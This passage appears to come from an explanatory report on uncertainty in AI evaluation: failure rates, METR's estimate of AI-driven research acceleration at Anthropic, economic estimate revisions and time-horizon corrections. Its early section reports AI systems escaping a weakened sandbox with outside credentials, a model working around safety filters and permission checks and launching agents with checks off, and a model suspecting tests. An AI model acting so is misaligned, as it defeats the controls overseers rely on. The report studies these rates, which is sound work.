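Much of the drop in the last row is what independent errors would produce, since a system that is right 97% of the time would then have an 89% chance of being right four times in a row. If the errors were all in a few families, the system would get about 97% of the families entirely right, and users could learn which kinds of question to avoid. The results are much closer to what independent errors would produce, so the errors seem to be spread over many families.

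Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the results do not give the error rate in ordinary use. They do show that a system can score near 100% on a single try and still have a reliability problem. Across all 18 systems, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

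### From a test rate to a rate in use

Some tests produce enough failures to measure the rate directly. Anthropic put its AI systems in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios. Most of these had no solution except escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists how often each system used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

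| AI system | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

With 1,800 independent scenarios, the margin of error for Mythos 5.2 would be about 0.8 percentage points. Its difference from Mythos 5 is therefore unlikely to be chance, though its difference from Opus 5.5 could easily be. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude systems that it suspected it was being tested, which could explain some of the improvement.

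The 3.1% also cannot be compared with a limit on failures in ordinary use until someone estimates how often ordinary tasks offer a similar temptation:

rate in use = share of tasks with an opportunity × rate when there is one

If one task in 10,000 offers such an opportunity, a rate of 3.1% means about 3 failures per million tasks, and 39% means 39. If one task in 100 does, the numbers are 310 and 3,900. An error in estimating how often the opportunity arises can therefore change the expected number of failures more than the whole improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 does.

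Anthropic's records for Mythos 5.1 suggest how much rates in sandbox tests and internal use can differ. The model used outside credentials or files in 21% of the sandbox scenarios. During internal use, monitoring detected it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting other AI agents with those checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs covered. The two figures count different behaviours in different units, and monitoring can miss cases. A rate below 0.01% could still mean nearly 100 detected cases per million outputs, and whether that is within the safety margin depends on a limit that Anthropic would have to choose.

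## A current case, how much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and it plans to have much stronger security and monitoring by then. Nobody can observe that speed-up directly, because progress has no natural unit and nobody can rerun the past year without AI for comparison.

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, an attempt to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 people. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased AI systems, figures on computing power, headcounts and spending on AI agents, according to METR's list, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded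 that Anthropic was improving its systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

### Two slopes and a break

Most of the evidence METR could publish consists of scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

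A simple model for such a change is a straight line that bends once:

score = a + b × (date) + c × (time since the break)

The last term is zero before the break. The score rises by b points a year before the break and b + c afterwards, so the speed-up is (b + c) ÷ b. If b is 14 and c is 12.6, the speed-up is 26.6 ÷ 14, or 1.9.

The estimated speed-up can depend heavily on the date of the break. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that a line through eight of its earlier systems rose by about 13.6 points a year, and that Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. If the break is six months before Mythos Preview, the extra 5.8 points add 11.6 points a year to the slope, for a speed-up of 1.85. If the break is two months before, they add 34.8 points a year, for a speed-up of 3.6. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's own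 April estimates as 1.86 and 4.28, depending on where the break was.

METR had more systems to work with. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they included three unreleased ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some systems left out, and that almost every version gave a speed-up of around two. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

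The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently because Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.4. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. In the year after October 2025, Anthropic made about 1.9 years of progress at the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year. A jump of 5.8 points equals about 0.4 years at that rate (5.8 ÷ 13.6), and subtracting it leaves a speed-up of about 1.5.

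However, Anthropic's earlier progress also came partly from larger training runs, so removing the jump only from the later period may be unfair. Another reply, from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, is that the benchmark scores are only the part of the evidence that Anthropic let METR publish and were not the main reason for its conclusion.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. When Epoch AI tested public measures of capability for an acceleration, it used the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which turns a steady doubling into a straight line. In plain hours, the same trend would look like an acceleration. Similarly, a version of the AECI stretched at the top would fit the test scores equally well but show a larger speed-up.

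### Why the judged range is wider

METR's overall judgement is a speed-up of about 2, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The ends of that range differ by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.9 for the statistical interval.

The statistical interval allows for the scatter of AI systems around the fitted trend, but it assumes that the AECI measures the right thing and that the earlier pace is a fair baseline. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, lists the errors METR worries about. The estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, or because the AECI sometimes understates real effects. Rodriguez gives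 the example of mathematics, where test scores have not accelerated much even though AI systems are now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

The two ranges also describe slightly different quantities. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the judgement is about the pace in October 2026, which should be higher if progress is still speeding up.

METR gave no probability for its range, although Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval. The amount of structural uncertainty in the range depends heavily on that probability. If the structural errors are independent of the sampling errors, their squares add on a logarithmic scale. In that case, METR has allowed for structural errors of up to a factor of about 1.3 either way if 1.3 to 3 is a 95% range, or about 1.75 if it is an 80% range.

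The range came from discussion rather than a formula, so nobody outside METR can recompute it. METR reports that most project staff now hold this view but still disagree among themselves.

### From 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9

The published estimate of the speedup rose during the autumn. According to Mowshowitz, it was at least 1.5 in Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. It was 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's report.

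According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed the last change to the newer, unreleased systems in its data. The change from 1.5 to 1.7 may not be a revision, since "at least 1.5" is a lower limit and 1.7 is an estimate.

Rodriguez reports that METR also ran the private numbers behind Anthropic's August risk report and got 1.97, higher than any of the later figures. All of them are inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The three figures are therefore not a record of Anthropic getting faster week by week.

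Adding unreleased systems is reasonable because the aim is to measure progress inside the company, but the analyst has to date every system the same way. Suppose the analyst dates the older systems by their release, two months after training ended, and the unreleased ones by the end of training. Twelve months of progress would then appear to take ten, making the later slope 20% too steep, which is a bigger change than the one from 1.7 to 1.9.

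### Where the 80% comes from

METR estimates that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, not of all progress, and says this number is very uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled, the increase equals the old pace, and AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

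METR reached the figure partly by ruling out other causes of the acceleration. It is confident that training compute, the computing power used to train AI systems, did not grow faster than before. A wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez, none of these can explain why it has lasted so long.

The timing also fits, since the break comes at about the point when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and if so, the break would have appeared around then even with less help from AI. The evidence for 2026 is more direct. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude did almost none of the company's research from start to finish early in the year and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. Researchers also told METR that AI had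 sped up their work. One described finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say which of them depended on hidden evidence. Readers can therefore question the trend in the AECI scores, as Ord did, but they cannot find out whether 80% should be 50%, which would mean that AI multiplies the pace by only 1.3.

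Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

Full access to the evidence would not have settled the question. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it.

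### Eight times as much code

Another way to estimate the speedup starts with how much code Anthropic's staff produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026, staff merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic added that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In July, Thomas Kwa of METR used economic models to work out what the eightfold rise implies for a researcher's total output. Kwa calls the increase in output "researcher uplift". The conclusions are Kwa's own, and some colleagues disagree with them.

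The simplest version is the Cobb-Douglas model, which economists use when production needs more than one input:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half and assumes that AI does not help with other work. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

This model fixes how easily code can replace other work. A more general model, called CES, lets this vary through a number σ, which is higher when code is a better substitute. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else.

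| σ | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because the eightfold rise is already known. If extra code is worth little, researchers will spend less time coding and more on other work, so coding must have become enormously faster for output to rise eightfold. If extra code is worth a lot, they will spend nearly all their time on it, and a smaller speedup is enough. Kwa considers the first row implausible, since Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding.

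The close agreement between rows is only limited evidence that the estimates are right, because every row uses the same eightfold figure and the same β. If researchers had spent 30% of their time coding before AI, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 8^0.3, or 1.9. At 70% it would be 4.3. The share of time spent coding matters far more here than the choice of economic model. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people said was reasonable.

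AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa models this by splitting code into two kinds, the estimated uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. All the estimates fall if AI systems also write longer code for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers using AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. With a middle figure of 1.83, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4, and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as code for a diagram of every task in a project. After considering these effects, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5.

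A researcher who gets 2.5 times as much done does not make the whole company 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

overall speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute held constant, an uplift of 2.83 gives an overall speed-up of 1.77, and doubling the overall pace would require an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 gives 1.66, very close to the 1.7 that METR's figures imply for AI's own contribution. The match is partly luck, since Kwa wrote three months earlier and the exponents are guesses.

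### Trials and staff surveys

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. AI systems have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

Repeating that trial has become difficult. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation that many developers now refuse to take part because they do not want to work without AI. Those who refuse probably gain the most from AI, so a trial of the rest will underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Some developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task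 took.

METR's randomised pilot on a fixed task found a speed-up of 1.8. Fixing the task stops people from choosing work that suits AI, which would inflate the result. But the figure applies only to that task, and researchers do many others in a week.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff give much higher numbers. In March, the median respondent said AI had increased their output fourfold. In informal Slack polls in October, people using the company's best internal system estimated that they were 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

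Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes even the fourfold figure as very unlikely if it means that AI is as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. People who report such a figure may mean something narrower. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring and asked separately about speed and value. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would otherwise have taken ten. If the dashboard is worth only an hour of ordinary work, AI has increased the researcher's speed tenfold without increasing the value of that hour.

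The next table uses Greenblatt's formula, with compute held constant, to put estimates from the different methods on one scale. It treats each figure as if it applied to all of a researcher's work, which overstates the speedups implied by the pilot and the surveys.

| Evidence | Reported speed-up | Implied overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's fixed-task pilot | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Kwa, allowing for longer code | 1.84–2.08 | 1.4–1.5 |
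| Kwa, Cobb-Douglas | 2.83 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic staff survey, March | 4 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic Slack polls, October | 12 | 3.9 |

The Slack polls imply more acceleration than the top of METR's range, even though that range covers all causes of acceleration, not just AI. The other rows are compatible with METR's judgement but only partly independent of it, since Kwa and the surveys also rely on reports from Anthropic and its staff.

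### Growing inputs and computing power

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano object that growing inputs explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic has been adding resources of many kinds, which should produce more progress even if its researchers work exactly as before. The effect could be large, because Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which in Greenblatt's formula multiplies the effective research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year.

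METR answers that compute can explain the steeper slope only if compute growth sped up. If compute tripled every year both before and after October 2025, the earlier slope already includes its contribution. METR had a similar doubt at first. It thought a clear acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on compute, so an acceleration would require remarkable growth in some other input. It concluded that this input was mostly AI.

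This answers the objection for training compute but not for Anthropic's other purchases. METR lists causes other than AI among the reasons its estimate could be too high, and the detailed figures an economist would need to separate AI's contribution from those other causes are not public.

Part of the disagreement may also be about how to count. When Anthropic spends more on running AI agents, an economist could count that as a growing input, while METR could count it as AI speeding up research. METR's way seems better for judging risk, because the spending produces progress only because the agents are capable, and it produces more each time they improve. The threshold is meant to detect this feedback.

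### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before because its systems had become too capable for its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

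METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the previous report, from February, whose case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR published its review of the August report on the same day as its own assessment. It agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold. Both findings can be true because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic had written that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR's estimate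 from the private numbers was 1.97, but its interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to show whether the speedup was above or below 2.

The chance of a crossing depends on what the threshold means. If it means twice the historical pace, METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 gives a chance of about 40%, using the upper half of its interval, and METR's overall judgement gives about 50%. If it means twice the pace Anthropic would have without AI, the total would have to reach 2.4 times the historical pace, with other causes alone raising it to 1.2 times. The chance of that is about 20%, if 1.3 to 3 is a 95% range. These chances are all too high to rule out a crossing, but none makes one more likely than not.

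Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in its latest stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next systems. Anthropic had not said what it would do as a result, only that it was evaluating the implications.

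## Reporting wide intervals and revising them

For decades, economists have estimated quantities that nobody can observe and revised the estimates as more data arrived. They call the estimates available on a given date a vintage, and by comparing vintages they can see how much the early estimates changed and why. Estimates of AI capability also change after publication, as the figures for Anthropic's speed-up did during the autumn.

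### The output gap

The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it can sustain. A positive gap suggests that the economy is overheating, and a central bank may raise interest rates to prevent inflation. A negative gap suggests that workers and factories are standing idle. Statisticians can measure actual output, but they have to infer sustainable output, usually by fitting a trend:

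output gap = log(actual output) − log(trend output)

In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) used eight methods to estimate the US output gap for each quarter from 1966 to 1997. They compared estimates based on the data available at the time with estimates based on the data available in early 2000. For the bottom of the 1975 recession, the simplest method, a straight-line trend, put output about 10% below trend using the data available at the time, but roughly on trend using the later data.

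The typical (root-mean-square) revision ranged from 1.8 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the method. For six of the eight methods, it was larger than the standard deviation of the final gap. The early and final estimates had opposite signs in 22% to 49% of quarters, so early estimates from the worst methods were little better than chance at showing whether output was above or below trend.

To find the cause, Orphanides and van Norden added an intermediate estimate, which used the revised data but only up to the quarter in question:

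total revision = (intermediate − early) + (final − intermediate)

The first bracket is the effect of corrections to published data. The second is the effect of later observations, which change the fitted trend.

| Trend | Total revision | From revised data | From later observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.12 | 1.44 | 4.34 |
| Straight line with a bend in 1973 | 1.78 | 1.10 | 1.51 |
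| Quadratic curve | 2.91 | 1.06 | 2.63 |
| Hodrick-Prescott filter (a smooth curve) | 1.83 | 0.66 | 1.60 |

The figures are root-mean-square revisions in percentage points, so the two parts do not add up to the total. Later observations mattered more for all four trends. Even perfect data would have left the early estimates unreliable, because the latest point on a trend is hard to estimate until later observations arrive.

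Four of the methods also gave standard errors. A model by the economist Kenneth Kuttner, which uses inflation as well as output, implied typical revisions of about 1.3 points, but the actual revisions were about 4. The model assumes constant long-run growth, and its intervals did not allow for that assumption being wrong, but US growth slowed during the period.

The Harvey-Clark model lets long-run growth drift. It estimated its uncertainty accurately, implying revisions of 1.75 points when the actual ones were 1.82. But its 95% interval for the output gap included zero in virtually every quarter for 32 years, so a central bank could hardly ever have used it to tell whether the economy was overheating. Kuttner's model seemed much more informative only because its intervals were too narrow.

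Revisions probably understate the errors, since the final estimate is uncertain too. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* shows that the measured reliability also depends on which vintage counts as final. The large apparent improvement in the reliability of the Federal Reserve's estimates since the mid-1990s is much smaller if the final vintage includes revisions made after the global financial crisis.

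Using revised data can also make a method look more useful than it was. In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, Orphanides and van Norden found that many output gaps calculated with hindsight predicted inflation well, but the early estimates did much worse. A test of whether a capability index would have given early warning of a danger should therefore use the scores available at the time.

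### The natural rate of interest

The natural rate of interest is the inflation-adjusted short-term rate that economists expect when the economy is at full strength and inflation is stable. If the actual rate is above it, borrowing costs tend to slow the economy. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes estimates from two related models, Laubach-Williams and Holston-Laubach-Williams. Both infer the natural rate from output, inflation and interest rates, and attribute it to trend growth and a catch-all factor that might include demographics or government debt.

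*Comparing Apples to Apples* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, compares estimates of the natural rate of interest made with the data available at the time. Between 2019 and 2024, the Holston-Laubach-Williams estimate rose by a quarter of a percentage point, to about 0.75%, while the Laubach-Williams estimate rose by half a percentage point.

That disagreement is small compared with the uncertainty within such models. *Survey Measures of the Natural Rate of Interest* reports that their standard errors can be several percentage points. With a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval centered on 0.75% would run from about −3.2% to 4.7%, so an inflation-adjusted interest rate of 2% could be holding the economy back or stimulating it.

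Policymakers use the estimates anyway, mostly to argue about long-run changes. In July 2024, John Williams, the New York Fed's president and a co-creator of both models, cited them against claims that the natural rate had risen since the pandemic. Bloomberg's *Fed's Williams Says Estimates Show 'Low R-Star Regime Endures'* (2024) reports that he stressed a two-point decline over 30 years in both the US and eurozone estimates. A change over many years can be easier to estimate than the current level, as with METR's time horizons. But two closely related models can also share errors in the trend, so their agreement is limited evidence for the decline.

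The bank has also shown when to stop publishing. In November 2020, it suspended the estimates because the pandemic had caused swings in output that the models were not built to handle. It resumed in May 2023 with modified models, which gave nearly the same results as the old ones for the years before the pandemic. Economists at the bank later filled the gap with estimates labeled "synthetic real-time" to show that they apply a later method to the data available at the time.

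### Why estimates of AI capability change

METR and Epoch AI have revised their estimates for four main reasons, and only some of the revisions involve new evidence about the AI system itself.

| Cause | Example | New evidence about the AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| New or corrected tasks | METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | yes |
| Corrected error in the analysis | METR's correction of March 2026 | no |
| New scores for other AI systems | any refit of the Epoch Capabilities Index | only indirectly |
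| New statistical method | Epoch AI's change to a Bayesian model | no |

**New tasks.** For Time Horizon 1.1, its enlarged collection of January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the descriptions or human times of another 53. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 AI systems, including these:

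| AI system | Old estimate and 95% interval, in minutes | New estimate, in minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 | +11% |

All but one of these new estimates fall within the old intervals. The trend changed because the early estimates fell and the later ones rose. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, released 29 months later, the old figures imply a doubling time of about 6.2 months and the new ones about 4.9. Roughly half the difference comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4. METR's own fit to systems released since 2023 shows a similar change, from 165 days to 131.

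No AI system had improved between METR's two sets of estimates, but the estimated rate of progress rose. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an online forum post, calls this faster rate the most relevant news in the update. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so what it measures has also changed slightly.

METR replaced its testing software at the same time, and tried to separate the two effects by running some AI systems on the old tasks with the new software. For o3, the new software lowered the estimate from 94 minutes to 78, and the new tasks then raised it to 121. The software made much less difference on the new tasks, where METR estimated 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. The size of each effect therefore depends on which change the analyst makes first, and some of the difference is chance variation between runs.

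On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error by removing a penalty from its fitting software. The penalty had flattened the success curves, which raised the estimated horizons of strong AI systems and lowered those of weak ones. Suppose a strong system passes 80% of one-hour tasks. With a slope β of 0.8, its 50% horizon is 4^(1/0.8), or about 5.7 hours. Flattening the slope to 0.7 while keeping the 80% result raises the horizon to 7.2 hours. For a weak system that passes 20% of one-hour tasks, the same flattening lowers the horizon from about 10.6 minutes to 8.3.

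Removing the penalty therefore tended to lower the 50% horizons of the strongest systems, by up to 20%, and raise those of the weakest. On its own, this correction makes progress look slower, whereas the new tasks had made it look faster.

People can keep quoting old figures after a correction. In an April article, Lee gives the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate as 12 hours but quotes Joel Becker of METR putting it at about 14.5. The first figure is 17% lower, about what the correction would produce. Without dates, a reader could easily mistake the two figures for a disagreement.

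Epoch AI fits all the abilities and benchmark difficulties in its index together, so new results for one AI system can change the score of another that nobody has retested. In the earlier example with two benchmarks, only system Y took both. Its results put the hard benchmark 3 units above the easy one, and system Z, which took only the hard one, had a capability of 4. Suppose a new system scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one, which puts the benchmarks only 2 units apart. If the new fit puts the gap at 2.5 units, Z's capability falls to 3.5.

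The scale can move as well. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose their abilities before this conversion are 0 and 2, and a newer system's is 4. The newer system's index is

130 + 20 × (4 ÷ 2) = 170

If new data lower GPT-5's ability to 1.9, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the newer system rises to about 172.

In 2026, Epoch AI changed the index to a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new model's uncertainty estimates are better justified. The model cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Within weeks, Tim H (2026) criticised this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

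This sensitivity arises because the logistic curve never reaches 100%. On ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle benchmark with a slope of 0.21, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% corresponds to 44 points above. The system's other scores limit the effect on its index, but the value an analyst substitutes for a perfect score is still partly a guess about how far above the benchmark the system is.

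### What to put in a report

The New York Fed sets a good example on its page *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*. It offers its current estimates and those made with the data available in each period as separate downloads, along with the code for both models. It also keeps the older code, explains how a large revision of the national accounts in 2018 affected the results, and states that the estimates are not official forecasts. It lists release dates in advance, so readers need not wonder whether it timed an update to suit an argument.

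METR's page keeps the Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 results, links to the data and code, and lists changes by date. In the 3 March entry, METR says only that it corrected a regularization mistake that affected its measurements. Readers need another document to learn how much the estimates changed.

A short entry could contain everything a reader needs. For Claude Opus 4.6, it might look like this:

- **Quantity:** 50% time horizon on METR's 228 tasks, mostly in software.
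- **Estimate:** 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours.
- **What the interval covers:** chance variation in the choice of tasks and in the system's attempts.
- **Other reasonable assumptions:** estimates of about 5 to 12 hours, depending on the curve, the correction for timing errors and the use of public tasks.
- **Version:** 3 March 2026, replacing an estimate of about 14.5 hours from 20 February.
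- **Reason for the change:** METR removed a penalty that made the curve too shallow. The test results did not change.

The third line prevents the common mistake of comparing the widths of intervals that cover different errors. In Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no uncertainty, but only because Epoch AI uses them to define the scale. Every other interval describes a system's position relative to those two.

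Keeping old vintages also lets readers judge an estimate fairly. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* points out that an inaccurate central estimate can still be useful if the outcome falls within the stated range. Readers can check whether it did only if the publisher has kept the original range.

### When to publish only a bound

A lower bound is better than a central estimate when the data limit a quantity only from below. METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is an example. Evaluators could find such cases by fitting several reasonable curves to the same results. If the lower limit hardly changes between curves but the upper limit changes several-fold, the upper limit depends mainly on the choice of curve.

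They could also remove or add single tasks. Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the Opus 4.6 estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged task collection as nearly saturated.

Anyone fitting a trend needs to treat a bound differently from an ordinary estimate. Entering "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 would tend to make progress look too slow, and leaving it out would discard the result for one of the strongest systems. Statisticians call such a value censored. In the likelihood, they replace the probability of exactly 16 hours with the probability of 16 hours or more, so a trend passing through 30 hours is not penalized for being above the bound.

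Sometimes the evidence doesn't support even a bound. If an evaluator discovered that an AI system had trained on the answers to many of the tasks, its passes would no longer support a lower limit. The evaluator should then withdraw the estimate until there is a test whose answers the system hasn't trained on, much as the New York bank withdrew its estimates when the pandemic violated its models' assumptions.

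### How readers take intervals

Readers can ignore a wide interval or read too much into it. METR's staff have urged people not to treat the Opus 4.6 result as certain. Lee reports that METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The opposite mistake is to assume that two AI systems are indistinguishable because their intervals overlap. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes METR's test for failing to separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet because their intervals overlap substantially. Its author considers Claude 3.5 Sonnet obviously more capable. These are anecdotes about a few readers, but the statistical mistake is easy to demonstrate.

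In Time Horizon 1.1, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes, with an interval of 74 to 201, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of 60 minutes, with an interval of 32 to 106. The intervals overlap between 74 and 106 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the standard errors are about 0.25 and 0.31, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25² + 0.31² − 2 × ρ × 0.25 × 0.31)

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are independent, o3's horizon is between 0.9 and 4.4 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so o3 might not be ahead. But both systems took the same tasks, so their errors are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the range is 1.2 to 3.5 times, and o3 is clearly ahead despite the overlap.

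Readers cannot do this calculation from METR's published intervals because they do not know the correlation, and METR resamples the tasks separately for each system. METR could instead use the same resampled tasks for both systems and publish an interval for the ratio. Epoch AI's Bayesian index makes such comparisons easier because it estimates all the systems' capabilities together and can give the probability that one system is more capable than another.

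## Checking an estimate when the truth is never seen

Evaluators can't compare an estimated time horizon with the true one, but they can test the method on problems with known answers, look at how well its past intervals held up, and compare its results with other measures and with real work. Each check catches only some errors, so a method can pass several and still be badly wrong.

### Making up the answer

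The simplest way to know the right answer is to invent it. An analyst could test METR's method as follows:

1. Choose a true horizon and slope for an imaginary AI system, such as 12 hours and 0.6.
2. Use random numbers to decide whether the system passes each task in METR's collection, with the probabilities that the curve gives.
3. Estimate the horizon and its 95% interval from these invented results.
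4. Repeat this 500 times and count how often the interval contains 12 hours.

If the method works, the percentage should be between about 93% and 97%. METR (2026) fits each AI system's curve separately, so the analyst needs only one imaginary system at a time.

Simulated data are good for finding mistakes in software. Single simulated estimates easily vary by a factor of two, so one alone would not have exposed the penalty that METR removed from its software in March 2026. But the average of 1,000 such estimates would have a standard error of about 2%, so a consistent error of 20% would stand out.

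A simulation contains only the problems that the analyst puts into it. In the earlier example of 20 tasks, each in five near-identical versions, an interval labelled 95% contained the true value only 62% of the time. An analyst who simulated 100 unrelated tasks would get 95% and wrongly conclude that the interval was reliable. The simulation would show the error only if it included the near-copies, and an analyst who suspected them would probably have corrected for them already.

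### Treating one model as the truth

Climate scientists use a harder test, called a perfect-model test. They pick one climate simulation and treat its output up to today as if it were observations of the real Earth. They then use those observations and the other simulations to predict the chosen simulation's future warming. They can check the prediction immediately because they have that simulation's whole run. They repeat this with each simulation in turn.

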